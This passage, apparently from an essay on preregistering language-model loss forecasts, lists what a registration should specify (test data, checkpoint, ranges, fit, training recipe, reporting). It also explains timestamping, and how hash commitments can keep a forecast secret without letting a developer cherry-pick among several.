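- **The loss itself.** Name the test text, tokenizer and context length, and say how to average over sources. A longer context usually lowers the loss by itself, because the model sees more of each document. Some mixture-of-experts models skip a token when its expert is full, so the registration should say whether this can happen during the evaluation. Li and Liu used a version of the Paloma loss with no skipping.
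- **The checkpoint to score.** The end of training is ambiguous if the developer extends the context or changes the data in a final phase.
- **A range.** Give a 90% range for the single run, and the forecast from a simple benchmark.
- **The fit.** Publish the fit set, the equation, the unrounded coefficients and the other equations tried.
- **The recipe.** List the planned changes and the steps at which they will happen. A formula is better than a promise to tune well. Marin set the learning rate of its 535-billion-parameter model from the number of tokens, the model's width and the batch size. With those three numbers, anyone can calculate that the parts trained with the Adam optimizer should use about 0.00076, and check that they did.
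- **Unplanned changes.** Decide which ones would make the forecast inapplicable. Restarting from a recent checkpoint after a hardware failure should not matter, but replacing a third of the data should.
- **Reporting.** Commit to publishing the signed error in nats, even if the developer abandons the run.

The date of a forecast must also be credible. Li and Liu relied on a timestamp in their version-control system, which they distinguish from an independent registry. The person who commits a file can usually set such a timestamp, so a public post on a site that someone else runs is stronger evidence.

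A company can register a forecast while keeping its expected loss secret until after the run. It publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the forecast file, and releases the file after the run so that anyone can check that the two match. The file should include random text, because otherwise an outsider could calculate the hash for every plausible loss and find the one that matches. The company should also say how many hashes it has published for the run and release the file behind each one, since otherwise it could register 20 forecasts and reveal only the most accurate.
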